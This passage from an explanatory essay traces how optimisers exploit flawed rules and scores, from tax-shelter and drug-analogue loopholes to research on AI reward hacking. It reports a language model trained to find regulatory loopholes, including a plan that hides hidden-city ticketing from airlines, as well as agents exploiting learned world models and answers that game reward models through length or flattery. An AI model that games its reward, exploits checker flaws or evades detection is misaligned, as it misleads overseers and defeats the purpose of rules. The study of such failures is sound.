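| Sale and leaseback, followed by a lease to a replacement tenant | The parties didn't count the replacement tenant's lease | Regulations of April 1996 that add the two leases together |
| Lease-in/lease-out (LILO) | The company rents the property instead of buying it, so it deducts rent and not depreciation | A ruling and new regulations in 1999 |
| Sale-in/lease-out (SILO) with a service contract | A service contract takes the place of the replacement lease, and a true service contract isn't a lease | The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 |

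In a simplified LILO that Shvedov describes, a company rents property from a city for 34 years and immediately rents it back to the city for 20. The company pays $89 million in advance and deducts it over the first six years, at about $15 million a year, but receives the city's rent over 20 years. In *Rev. Rul. 99-14* (1999), the IRS disallowed the deductions for a LILO of this kind. The new regulations treated the advance payment as a loan.

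The industry then went back to the sale and leaseback, replacing the banned part. The IRS calls SILOs "very similar" to LILOs in form and structure. In the IRS's example, for every $105 of property, the company puts up $15 of its own money and borrows $90 from two banks. The city deposits $90 with banks that usually belong to the same groups as the lenders, and puts $9 in safe bonds. The deposits and bonds pay the city's rent and will help it buy the property back. The city keeps the remaining $6 as its reward for taking part.

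The service contract solved two problems. The company wanted to be sure that the city would buy the property back, but requiring it to do so would have shown that the city had never really given the property up. So the city could either buy it back or find somebody to take on a burdensome service contract, and buying was easier. The contract also wasn't a lease, so the parties didn't count it towards the 125%.

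This is the best match so far for the nearest unblocked strategy. The regulators forbade the replacement lease, and the industry eventually found another arrangement that served the same purpose under a different name. Shvedov reports that some deals as late as 2002 were SILOs for federal tax and LILOs for state tax, so the parties used whichever form each set of rules still allowed. The industry also favoured equipment that Congress had exempted from the Pickle rule, such as computers, and kept looking for other assets that would qualify. But bankers had sold earlier versions of the SILO since the early 1990s, so they could return to a familiar design rather than invent everything after each ban.

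In 2002 New York's transit authority sold $1.18 billion of subway cars to the bank Wachovia and the tobacco company Altria, and leased them back for 30 years. The authority made $104 million, and the people who arranged the deal took $23 million. Estimates of the total value of such deals varied from $15 billion to $190 billion a year, partly because abusive leases are hard to tell from ordinary ones.

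The 2004 Act finally counted service contracts as part of the lease. It also added a more general rule that limited a company's deductions from such a deal to its income from that deal, unless the deal met several conditions. This rule removed most of the reason to design a new version. A company might find another way to make a lease look shorter, but it could no longer use the resulting losses to reduce tax on its other profits. The IRS credits the Act with ending the use of SILOs.

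BOSS, another tax shelter of the period, is a less clear example than the name of its successor, "Son of Boss", suggests. Tax Notes' *IRS Attacks More Shelters* (2000) reports that the IRS shut down BOSS in late 1999 and acted against a group of similar schemes the following August. But promoters were already selling Son of Boss in the late 1990s, so at least some of it was a similar scheme that already existed and that the first ban had missed.

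### Judging a deal by its substance

Under the economic substance doctrine, American courts can ignore a transaction that does nothing except save tax, even if every document is in order and Congress hasn't named that form of avoidance. The doctrine is a standard, a broad test that somebody has to apply with judgement, while a rule such as "ten windows or more" settles in advance which cases it covers. In *Frank Lyon* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted a sale and leaseback because it had real business reasons and was more than a set of tax-avoidance features with "meaningless labels attached".

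Wells Fargo relied on that case when it claimed $115 million in deductions from SILOs for 2002. Judge Bryson wrote the appeal court's 2011 opinion in *Wells Fargo v. US*. Each transit agency had a choice on paper at the end of the lease, but the court asked what the agency would actually do. It upheld a finding that the agencies were "virtually certain" to buy their property back, which left "purely circular transactions", as the magazine CFO reported.

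Other investors did little better. According to the law firm Wood LLP, taxpayers lost all but one of the notable court cases over LILOs and SILOs from before the 2004 Act. More than two-thirds of those who received a settlement offer from the IRS in 2008 accepted it.

That is good evidence that a standard can reach deals nobody has listed, but weaker evidence that it stops people from making them. *Frank Lyon* was more than a decade old when the leasing deals began, and companies signed hundreds of them anyway. A standard that judges explain in enough detail starts to work like a set of thresholds, and the companies' advisers treated the doctrine as one more specification to satisfy. Courts had mentioned various signs of a genuine lease, and the IRS lists ten that taxpayers claimed to meet, often citing an appraiser's opinion. The lease and the service contract together had to last less than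 80% of the property's remaining life, so the advisers made sure they did.

Standards also make honest taxpayers less certain how their deals will be treated. Suppose a company would gain $1 million from an ordinary leaseback, but would lose $6 million if a court later called it a sham. If the company puts that risk at 20%, its expected result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6, a loss of $0.4 million. It will therefore drop the deal, even though nobody wanted to discourage it.

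Even judges can be unsure what the standard requires. In a later Wells Fargo case, a jury decided that a loan had a reasonable chance of making a profit before tax, but that the bank took it out solely for tax reasons. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the trial judge had to predict which test the appeal court would choose, because that court had avoided the question. Congress settled the question for transactions after March 2010. A deal must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial purpose other than tax.

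Britain chose a narrower standard in 2013 with its general anti-abuse rule, which applies only if entering into the arrangement can't reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. The repetition is deliberate: a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still let it pass if other sensible people could disagree. The tax authority also has to consult an independent panel before it uses the rule. These limits protect ordinary tax planning, but they also let through schemes that are merely dubious.

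### Drugs and their chemical cousins

Drug laws have a similar problem, except that the options are molecules. In April 2010 the British government banned mephedrone, a stimulant that dealers sold as plant food, together with a family of related compounds. Dealers soon began advertising naphyrone, which the ban didn't cover because it has two fused rings of carbon atoms and the ban's definition specified one. The government banned naphyrone that July. Makers of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, also switched to new compounds several times as the authorities banned the old ones. In 2014 the European Union's drugs agency received reports of 101 new substances, about two a week.

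The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead made it an offence to supply almost any substance for its psychoactive effect, with exemptions including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Listed drugs remained under the older law. A chemist no longer gains anything by changing a ring in the molecule, because the Act defines its target by the effect on the brain, which the new compound still has. The law had moved from a blacklist to something close to a whitelist, an idea that also appears in proposals for safer AI.

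A general ban still needs boundaries. In 2017, two prosecutions over nitrous oxide (laughing gas) collapsed because of doubts about whether the exemption for medicines covered it. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the exemption did not cover canisters sold for getting high.

The Home Office reviewed the Act in November 2018 and concluded that it had achieved most of its main aims. Shops had largely stopped selling the drugs openly. In England and Wales, the share of adults under 60 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% in 2015–16 to 0.4% in 2016–17. But use of synthetic cannabinoids remained high among prisoners and homeless people, street dealers took over part of the trade, and new substances continued to appear.

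A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall the Act caused, but the review describes a different failure from the one in 2010. The shops had been using a gap in the list, and most of them stopped when Parliament closed it. The street dealers were willing to break the law, so they didn't need a gap.

### Training a model inside the rules

The people in these stories already wanted to save tax or sell drugs. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a language model would find loopholes if it only received a score for doing well under a set of regulations. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings. Of these, 32 come from real regulations, in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, whose loopholes the authorities later closed by amendment. The researchers removed these amendments and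 kept them as an answer key. Another 20 settings contain invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds.

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose weights are public. Its prompt contained the regulation, the scoring rubric and any patches so far, and it wrote a plan in ordinary prose. A second language model, Gemini-3-flash, identified which of a fixed set of actions the plan involved, worked out the consequences from a hidden description of the setting, and gave a score. Nobody told Qwen to look for loopholes. When Qwen exploited one, the system wrote a patch for it and added the patch to the prompt for the next round.

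A standard run had ten rounds of six plans. The reward for each plan depended on the patches and on earlier scores:

R = 0, if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed

R = 0.5 + q, if it is valid but doesn't beat the best score so far

R = 1 + q, if it is valid and beats the best score so far

Here q is the rank of the plan's score among the valid plans in its round, scaled from 0 to 1. The program then subtracts the round's average reward from each plan's reward, and training makes plans with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

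For example, a round might have four plans when the best score so far is 100. One plan repeats a patched trick that would have scored 500. An ordinary, honest plan scores 40, a better one scores 90 and a new loophole scores 120. If q is 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three valid plans, the four rewards are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, which average 0.875.

| Plan | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Patched trick | 0 | −0.875 |
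| Honest plan scoring 40 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Honest plan scoring 90 | 1 | +0.125 |
| New loophole scoring 120 | 2 | +1.125 |

Training pushes the model away from the patched trick, slightly away from the weaker honest plan, and strongly towards the new loophole. So part of the shift to a new loophole is built into the reward, which gives nothing for old exploits and a bonus for beating the record. A record-breaking plan could be honest, but where loopholes score better than honest work, the bonus favors loopholes.

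### What the model found

Liu and colleagues compared the plans with the real amendments and measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of those amendments for which the model found the matching loophole, and precision is the share of the model's exploits that matched a real amendment. They gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans. Best-of-n sampling drew all 60 from the untrained model. Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of patches but never trained it. EvoPrompt kept the highest-scoring plans and had a language model combine and alter them.

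| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

Reinforcement learning did best on both measures, but its lead is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The untrained model found nearly nine-tenths as many loopholes as the trained one just by writing 60 plans. Showing it the patches, still without training, lowered its recall. The trained system's first exploit in each setting already covered 44.37% of the amendments on average, so later rounds of patching and searching added about 17 percentage points.

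One plan can cover that much because it can combine several tricks. In the airline setting, the traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. Qwen's plan included "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a connecting flight because it is cheaper than a direct flight to the stopover city, then leaves the airport at the stopover. It advised carrying only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the final destination. It also advised keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from such bookings, which is a way to avoid detection and has little to do with complying with the airline's contract. The plan matched nine of the ten real amendments.

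The model may also have memorized some of these loopholes, since they are real and well documented, and its training data probably covered hidden-city tickets. The fictional settings were meant to remove such familiar cues. In those settings, reinforcement learning reached 52.10% recall, behind best-of-n sampling at 60.60%. In the invented but realistic settings, it was about level with EvoPrompt. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planted loopholes, since a setting with one main flaw leaves little to find after the first success, but both explanations could be true.

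Memory may also explain Liu and colleagues' most striking case, in which the patches to a setting based on American drug patents followed the order of real reforms. The first patch closed a loophole that Congress closed in 2003. The next ones dealt with payments to delay cheap generic drugs, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress hasn't passed. A model trained on the debates over those bills could produce this sequence without discovering anything. Liu and colleagues call the match a tendency, not a guarantee.

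There is better evidence that training taught something general. A model trained only on the historical settings found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the settings that contained them. Four other open models, given the same training, matched between 46% and 52% of the historical amendments.

### A hundred rounds of patches

The group then extended five of the historical runs from 10 rounds to 100.

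| Setting | Loopholes found | Patches written | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The five runs together produced 219 loopholes and 198 patches, but Liu and colleagues found that many of the patches covered the visible wording of an exploit without blocking its mechanism. In the patent and credit card runs, the model kept the same scheme and reworded it to fit the latest patches. The nearest unblocked strategy claim predicts this behavior, although the evidence here comes from reading the plans, not from measuring how close each new plan was to the one before it.

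The group had Gemini estimate the smallest number of independent rules that would close each loophole. On average, the loopholes from reinforcement learning needed about as many rules as those from EvoPrompt, but they lasted longer in a separate test that checked all the methods' exploits against a shared list of rules, which grew over five rounds. A single rule often blocked EvoPrompt plans that looked different from one another.

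The long runs also show that patches can partly work. In three of the five runs, the best score came in the first 13 rounds, and in four, no plan passed in the final round. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding and patching loopholes never stabilizes, and the number of loopholes did keep rising, but the later ones earned less. The pass rate alone can't show whether the patches also ruled out honest plans, which matters to anyone subject to the regulations.

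Each setting takes points away for certain outcomes, such as 100 points if a social media account is suspended. When the group multiplied these penalties by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the loopholes, presumably because a good loophole avoids penalized outcomes. The group also tried making the model's outputs less varied during training. In three settings, the strongest version of this reduced average recall from 70% to 57%.

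### How far to trust the simulation

SocioHack uses Gemini for almost every role other than that of the model being trained. Gemini determines what a plan would achieve, writes the patches and checks whether a plan matches a real amendment. A systematic error in Gemini's judgments could therefore affect both the reward and the final result.

Liu and colleagues compared some of Gemini's judgements with people's. On 100 pairs of plans and amendments, Gemini's verdict matched the human label 93 times, though the two main annotators agreed with each other on only 83. In a separate check, people accepted Gemini's reading of a plan's actions in 89.8% of their judgements. The group also tested whether Qwen had simply learned which plans Gemini scores highly. Shown two plans for the same setting, Qwen picked the one with the higher Gemini score only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. That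 is reassuring, but training can shape what a model writes without enabling it to predict a score when asked.

None of these checks shows that a plan would work in practice, where a bank has to find a willing city and a traveller may meet an alert gate agent. The group presents the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic damage. They also suggest that a regulator could train a model against a draft rule and have experts examine whatever it finds. The Traveller organisers could have asked Lenat to test their rules in roughly this way.

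### What courts and penalties change

SocioHack's patches apply only to future plans. A model that finds a loophole in round three is rewarded for it in that round, and the patch arrives in round four. A court, however, can disallow a scheme that has already been used. Wells Fargo lost its 2002 deductions in a 2011 judgment, under a doctrine that already existed in 2002. Taxpayers who expect a judge to undo a scheme nine years later have less reason to search for one.

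How much less depends on the odds. Suppose a scheme saves $100 in tax and costs $10 in fees. If the authorities catch it, the taxpayer repays the $100 with a 20% penalty. With a probability p of being caught, the expected gain is

100(1 − p) − 20p − 10 = 90 − 120p,

which is positive whenever p is below 75%. A taxpayer who cares only about money should go ahead unless the authorities catch at least three schemes in four. Many people wouldn't, because they dislike breaking the law or fear for their reputation. An optimiser has such scruples only if its score includes them.

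The Son of Boss settlement suggests that even large repayments may not change people's habits much. By March 2005, the IRS had collected more than $3.2 billion from investors who gave up all their claimed losses, most of whom also paid a penalty of 10% or 20% (IRS, 2005). *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact*, a later report by government auditors, found that the settlement had little effect on how those investors filed and paid their taxes.

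Courts also have the advantage of being able to consider what a rule was for. An AI developer could try to build that into training by having a judge reject plans that defeat a rule's purpose, even if they don't break a written patch. But the judge would have to recognise such plans. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged 37% of them as exploits. It did well when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but badly when the plan exploited an ambiguous procedure or the way two institutions' rules fitted together. The leasing deals were of this less obvious kind, and training that punished only obvious exploits could end up favouring the others.

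## An agent that trained inside a learned model of a game

In SocioHack, a language model predicted what each plan would achieve, so a plan could score well just because the prediction was wrong. An older experiment shows this failure more clearly because the researchers could run the same agent in both a learned model of a game and the game itself. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive in a room from the video game Doom while monsters at the far end shot fireballs. The agent practised only inside a neural network's imitation of the game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

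The system has three parts. V, for vision, compresses each picture from the game into 64 numbers. M, for memory, uses those numbers and the agent's latest action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent dies. C, the controller, chooses the action. V and M have about six million adjustable parameters between them, and C is a simple formula with 1,088.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random, and trained V and M on the recordings. M then replaced the game. C chose an action and M generated the next moment, and this repeated until the agent died or time ran out. An evolutionary search tried many versions of C and moved towards those that survived longest.

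M was only a rough copy of Doom and couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. In early experiments, C learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball started to form, C could move so that it vanished. These tricks fail in the real game because its fireballs don't depend on M's mistakes. C also received M's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to letting a player see the game engine's memory.

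### Adding randomness to the imitation

M gives probabilities for several possible next moments, since a monster may or may not fire, and the program picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the pick is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If M gives a 5% chance that a monster fires next, that chance stays at 5% when τ is 1, rises to about 7% at 1.15, and falls to 0.3% at 0.5 and to less than one in a trillion at 0.1.

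Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random movement | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, C scored almost perfectly in the imitation and did slightly worse than random movement in the real game. The imitated monsters never fired whatever C did, so C had nothing to learn from, and this row isn't really a case of C finding a trick. The row for a temperature of 1 is a better example, because the monsters did fire and C still survived longer in the imitation than in the real game.

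More randomness helped because a trick for stopping fireballs works only if M responds to each movement in a particular way. When M's responses vary, the trick often fails and the search stops favouring it, while ordinary dodging still works. But at 1.30 the fireballs moved so erratically that C sometimes died by bad luck. The imagined score then depended less on skill, which made good controllers harder to pick out.

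Scores in the learned model were highest at a temperature of 0.10, which was not the best setting for the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find the best one. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that learned customer-service tasks by talking to a simulated user. Training with a predictable user (temperature 0.1) produced higher rewards but worse benchmark results than training with a more varied user (temperature 1.0).

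### Why more search finds larger errors

The same thing can happen whenever a search compares imperfect estimates. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution. About two-thirds of such errors lie between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by an average of 1.54. With 1,000 options, that average rises to 3.24. Searching through more options with equally accurate estimates therefore tends to select a larger error.

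In symbols, if each estimate F(x) equals the true value V(x) plus an error that averages zero, then

E[max F(x)] ≥ max V(x).

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this kind of bias from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages. *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces the name "optimizer's curse" for this bias to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

So far the error has only caused disappointment, because all the options were equally good. If we add a familiar option that is worth 2 and has an exact estimate, a search that also includes ten unfamiliar options chooses the familiar one 79% of the time. With 1,000 unfamiliar options, at least one almost always has an estimate above 2, so the search chooses that one and gets 0. The larger search leads to a worse outcome even though the estimates are no less accurate.

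Real models are also less accurate in some places than in others. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that uses data from randomly assigned treatments and predicts accurately overall. The treatment that looks best under this model still achieves nothing, because it lies where data are sparse and the model is wrong. Extreme options tend to be rare in the data, which links the optimizer's curse to edge instantiation.

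### Learned values and deliberate pessimism

An agent can also learn how good each action is without imitating the world. Its value function, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Q-learning, which came up earlier in connection with interruptions, trains the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action available there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum tends to select an overestimated action, and the formula passes that error back to the situation before. With ten worthless actions and the same random errors as above, the target is too high by 1.54γ on average.

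An agent that acts in the world will eventually try the overrated action and learn that it is worse than estimated. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it doesn't get this correction.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore makes the estimates deliberately low where data are thin. In simplified form, it adds a penalty to the usual training error:

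α × (average Q over actions the agent might choose − average Q over recorded actions).

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. A tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), explains that the usual training error anchors the values of recorded actions, so the penalty mostly lowers wrongly high values for unrecorded ones. With a suitable α, the learned value is provably a lower bound on the true value of the agent's current behaviour.

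In the earlier example, if the designers subtract 2 from every unfamiliar estimate, a search over 1,000 unfamiliar options picks one of them over the familiar option only about 3% of the time. With a million options, the search again almost always picks an unfamiliar one. Subtracting 4 instead reduces that to about one time in a thousand, even with a million options, so the penalty has to grow with the number of options searched, though much more slowly.

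Pessimism also rules out good options. If an unfamiliar option were truly worth 3, a deduction of 2 would make it lose to the familiar one 84% of the time. In practice, the agent can stay too close to the behaviour in its recordings. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings for two simulated walking and running robots, and found that Conservative Q-Learning did worse as the share of random recordings rose.

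### Planning with newer world models

World models are now much better, but planners still exploit some of them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that look for actions whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. One common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predictions, samples new sequences near those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They carried out the plan from every round, whereas most benchmarks report only how a whole episode ends.

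In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predictions kept improving. A run of 60 rounds ended at 28%.

To measure the fault, the group took the problems that a plan from at least one round had solved and calculated the share that the final plan failed, which they call the adversarial rate. It was 52% on Wall. Exploitation was common but far from universal across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less.

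Tian and colleagues compared several repairs on the Wall task.

| Method | Problems solved by the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Standard planner, 30 rounds | 39% |
| Standard planner with three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Standard planner stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty where five versions of the model disagree | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
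| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% |

Limiting the range of actions resembles a patch. It helped on Wall, but the adversarial rate stayed at 16% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The failing plans there combined permitted actions into sequences whose outcomes the model mispredicted. The disagreement penalty is a form of pessimism based on the assumption that models disagree most where there is little data.

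The round-trip check uses a small extra network to estimate the total movement that would lead from one predicted state to the next. It penalizes the planner if this estimate differs from the movement it planned. A false prediction often fails the check, because the planned actions wouldn't produce the states that the model predicts. But this check also has a drawback, since it cut success from 67% to 52% for one planner with a low adversarial rate.

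Wall is an unusual case, as the last row of the table shows. The recorded positions in its training data were wrong, so the model learned to predict only half of the real movement. The planner exploited that error by choosing actions that were too large. An agent can also recover from a bad plan by stopping to look and plan again. With shorter searches and a second plan, the standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems, almost the same as with the check.

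*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) gives weaker support. A planner given 4, 8 or 12 updates at one decision succeeded 9, 8 and 7 times out of 16, respectively, but all the changes came from a single scene.

Robots that train inside generated video have the same problem. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that video models predicted with those in a physics simulator. Standard models overestimated success rates, especially for poor policies, because they often showed a failed grasp as a success. The paper's training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

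In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started some imagined runs close to critical moments, such as those where the robot had been failing, so that prediction errors had less time to build up. They also recorded new runs after the robot's policy had improved and retrained the video model on them. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the average success rate was 51.1% before any imagined practice, 64.5% after an earlier method of imagined practice, and 80.0% after WoVR. The earlier method used a different video model, so the remedies may not account for the whole difference. The earlier method still raised the robot's success rate, which shows that an exploitable model can be useful. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), an agent called Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself.

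Other groups restrict the search. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) considers only actions near those the robot's existing policy would take, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to evaluate proposed plans and allows only short corrections to them.

### A wrong prediction compared with a wrong goal

Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the Doom agent to survive, so the goal was sound and the error was in the learned model's predictions. The machine that made tiny smiling faces predicted the results of its plans correctly but valued the wrong ones. In the notation used earlier, F(x) differs from V(x) in both cases. The search selects the option with the highest F, so it finds an extreme whether the error is in the goal or in the prediction.

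*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives parallel definitions of model exploitation and reward hacking. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real world would reverse the order. In reward hacking, a wrong reward causes the reversal. The paper proves that for large sets of policies, almost any imperfect model that doesn't rank all the policies correctly will reverse at least one pair. This doesn't guarantee that a particular search will reach a bad choice, and six of the planners Tian and colleagues tested rarely did. The paper also derives a planning horizon, a number of steps within which any such reversal must stay small.

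The two failures call for different remedies. Ha and Schmidhuber could detect the wrong prediction by running the controller in the real game, where its score fell sharply. Running the smiley-face machine in the real world would only confirm that it makes many faces. More experience improves predictions, and an agent that values real outcomes has a reason to seek it. Better predictions would only help the smiley-face machine make more faces. Learning from a failed prediction also requires surviving the failure, which is easy in Doom because the game restarts. A reward model combines the two problems, because it is a learned prediction of people's judgements that is then used as the goal.

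## Choosing and training answers against a learned reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to any question, and people can't judge every answer that a language model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model to imitate people's judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that someone prefers A:

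P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is 73%. If A scores 5 instead, it is 98%. Gradient descent adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, its score is the reward, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers without further training, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

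### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against a learned reward model before they get worse. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the group used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the group used most of these judgements to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. In the notation used earlier, the proxy's score is F and the gold score stands in for V. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

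To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer x, Q(x) is the starting model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the optimised model always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

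For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has rank u with probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. Putting this into the definition gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The group found that two simple curves fitted the average gold score, measured from the starting model's average. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

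R = d(α − βd), for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d), for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The group chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000.

### Where the true score peaks

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The following figures use invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

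| Answers to choose from (n) | KL in nats | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. The true score would return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, with a score of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the score to 1.79. In the experiment, larger proxies shifted the peak in the same way, because β fell while α stayed about the same. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and β again fell. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so d can't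 be used to compare the two methods.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger language model, with six billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a flawed score more, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

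Independent noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the noise and the true score were normally distributed with equal spread, a gain of 2 on the proxy would still bring an average true gain of 1, so more optimisation would help. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may score them higher even when they are far too long, which is a measurable form of the mechanism behind edge instantiation.

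A later paper, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), separates the effect of the score from the effect of training. It trained the same starting model for 150 steps against either an exact checker or a deliberately weakened one. Training against the exact checker raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With one of the weakened checkers, the true score fell to 0.667 while the checker's score was 0.940. One of the four kinds of flaw the paper tested did no harm.

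### What over-optimised answers look like

Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, the proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
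| 3,000 | A hole drilled in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared by n = 10, and then worse answers with higher proxy scores replaced it. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and here the gold score recovered. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows it was an imperfect substitute for people. The experiment can't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want.

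Other faults are easier to recognise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that give too much credit for length, bullet points, jargon and broad, vague statements. A reward model can also learn to favour flattery if the people comparing answers prefer the one that agrees with them. In a lecture on this kind of training, Lambert describes verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

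Set phrases can spread too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its models began using goblins and gremlins in metaphors with GPT-5.1. The company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 80 times as many mentions per response as the other responses. The habit had also spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward.

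Correcting one of these faults doesn't necessarily cure the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Adding a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This is consistent with the nearest unblocked strategy claim, though the result alone doesn't show what, if anything, replaced length.

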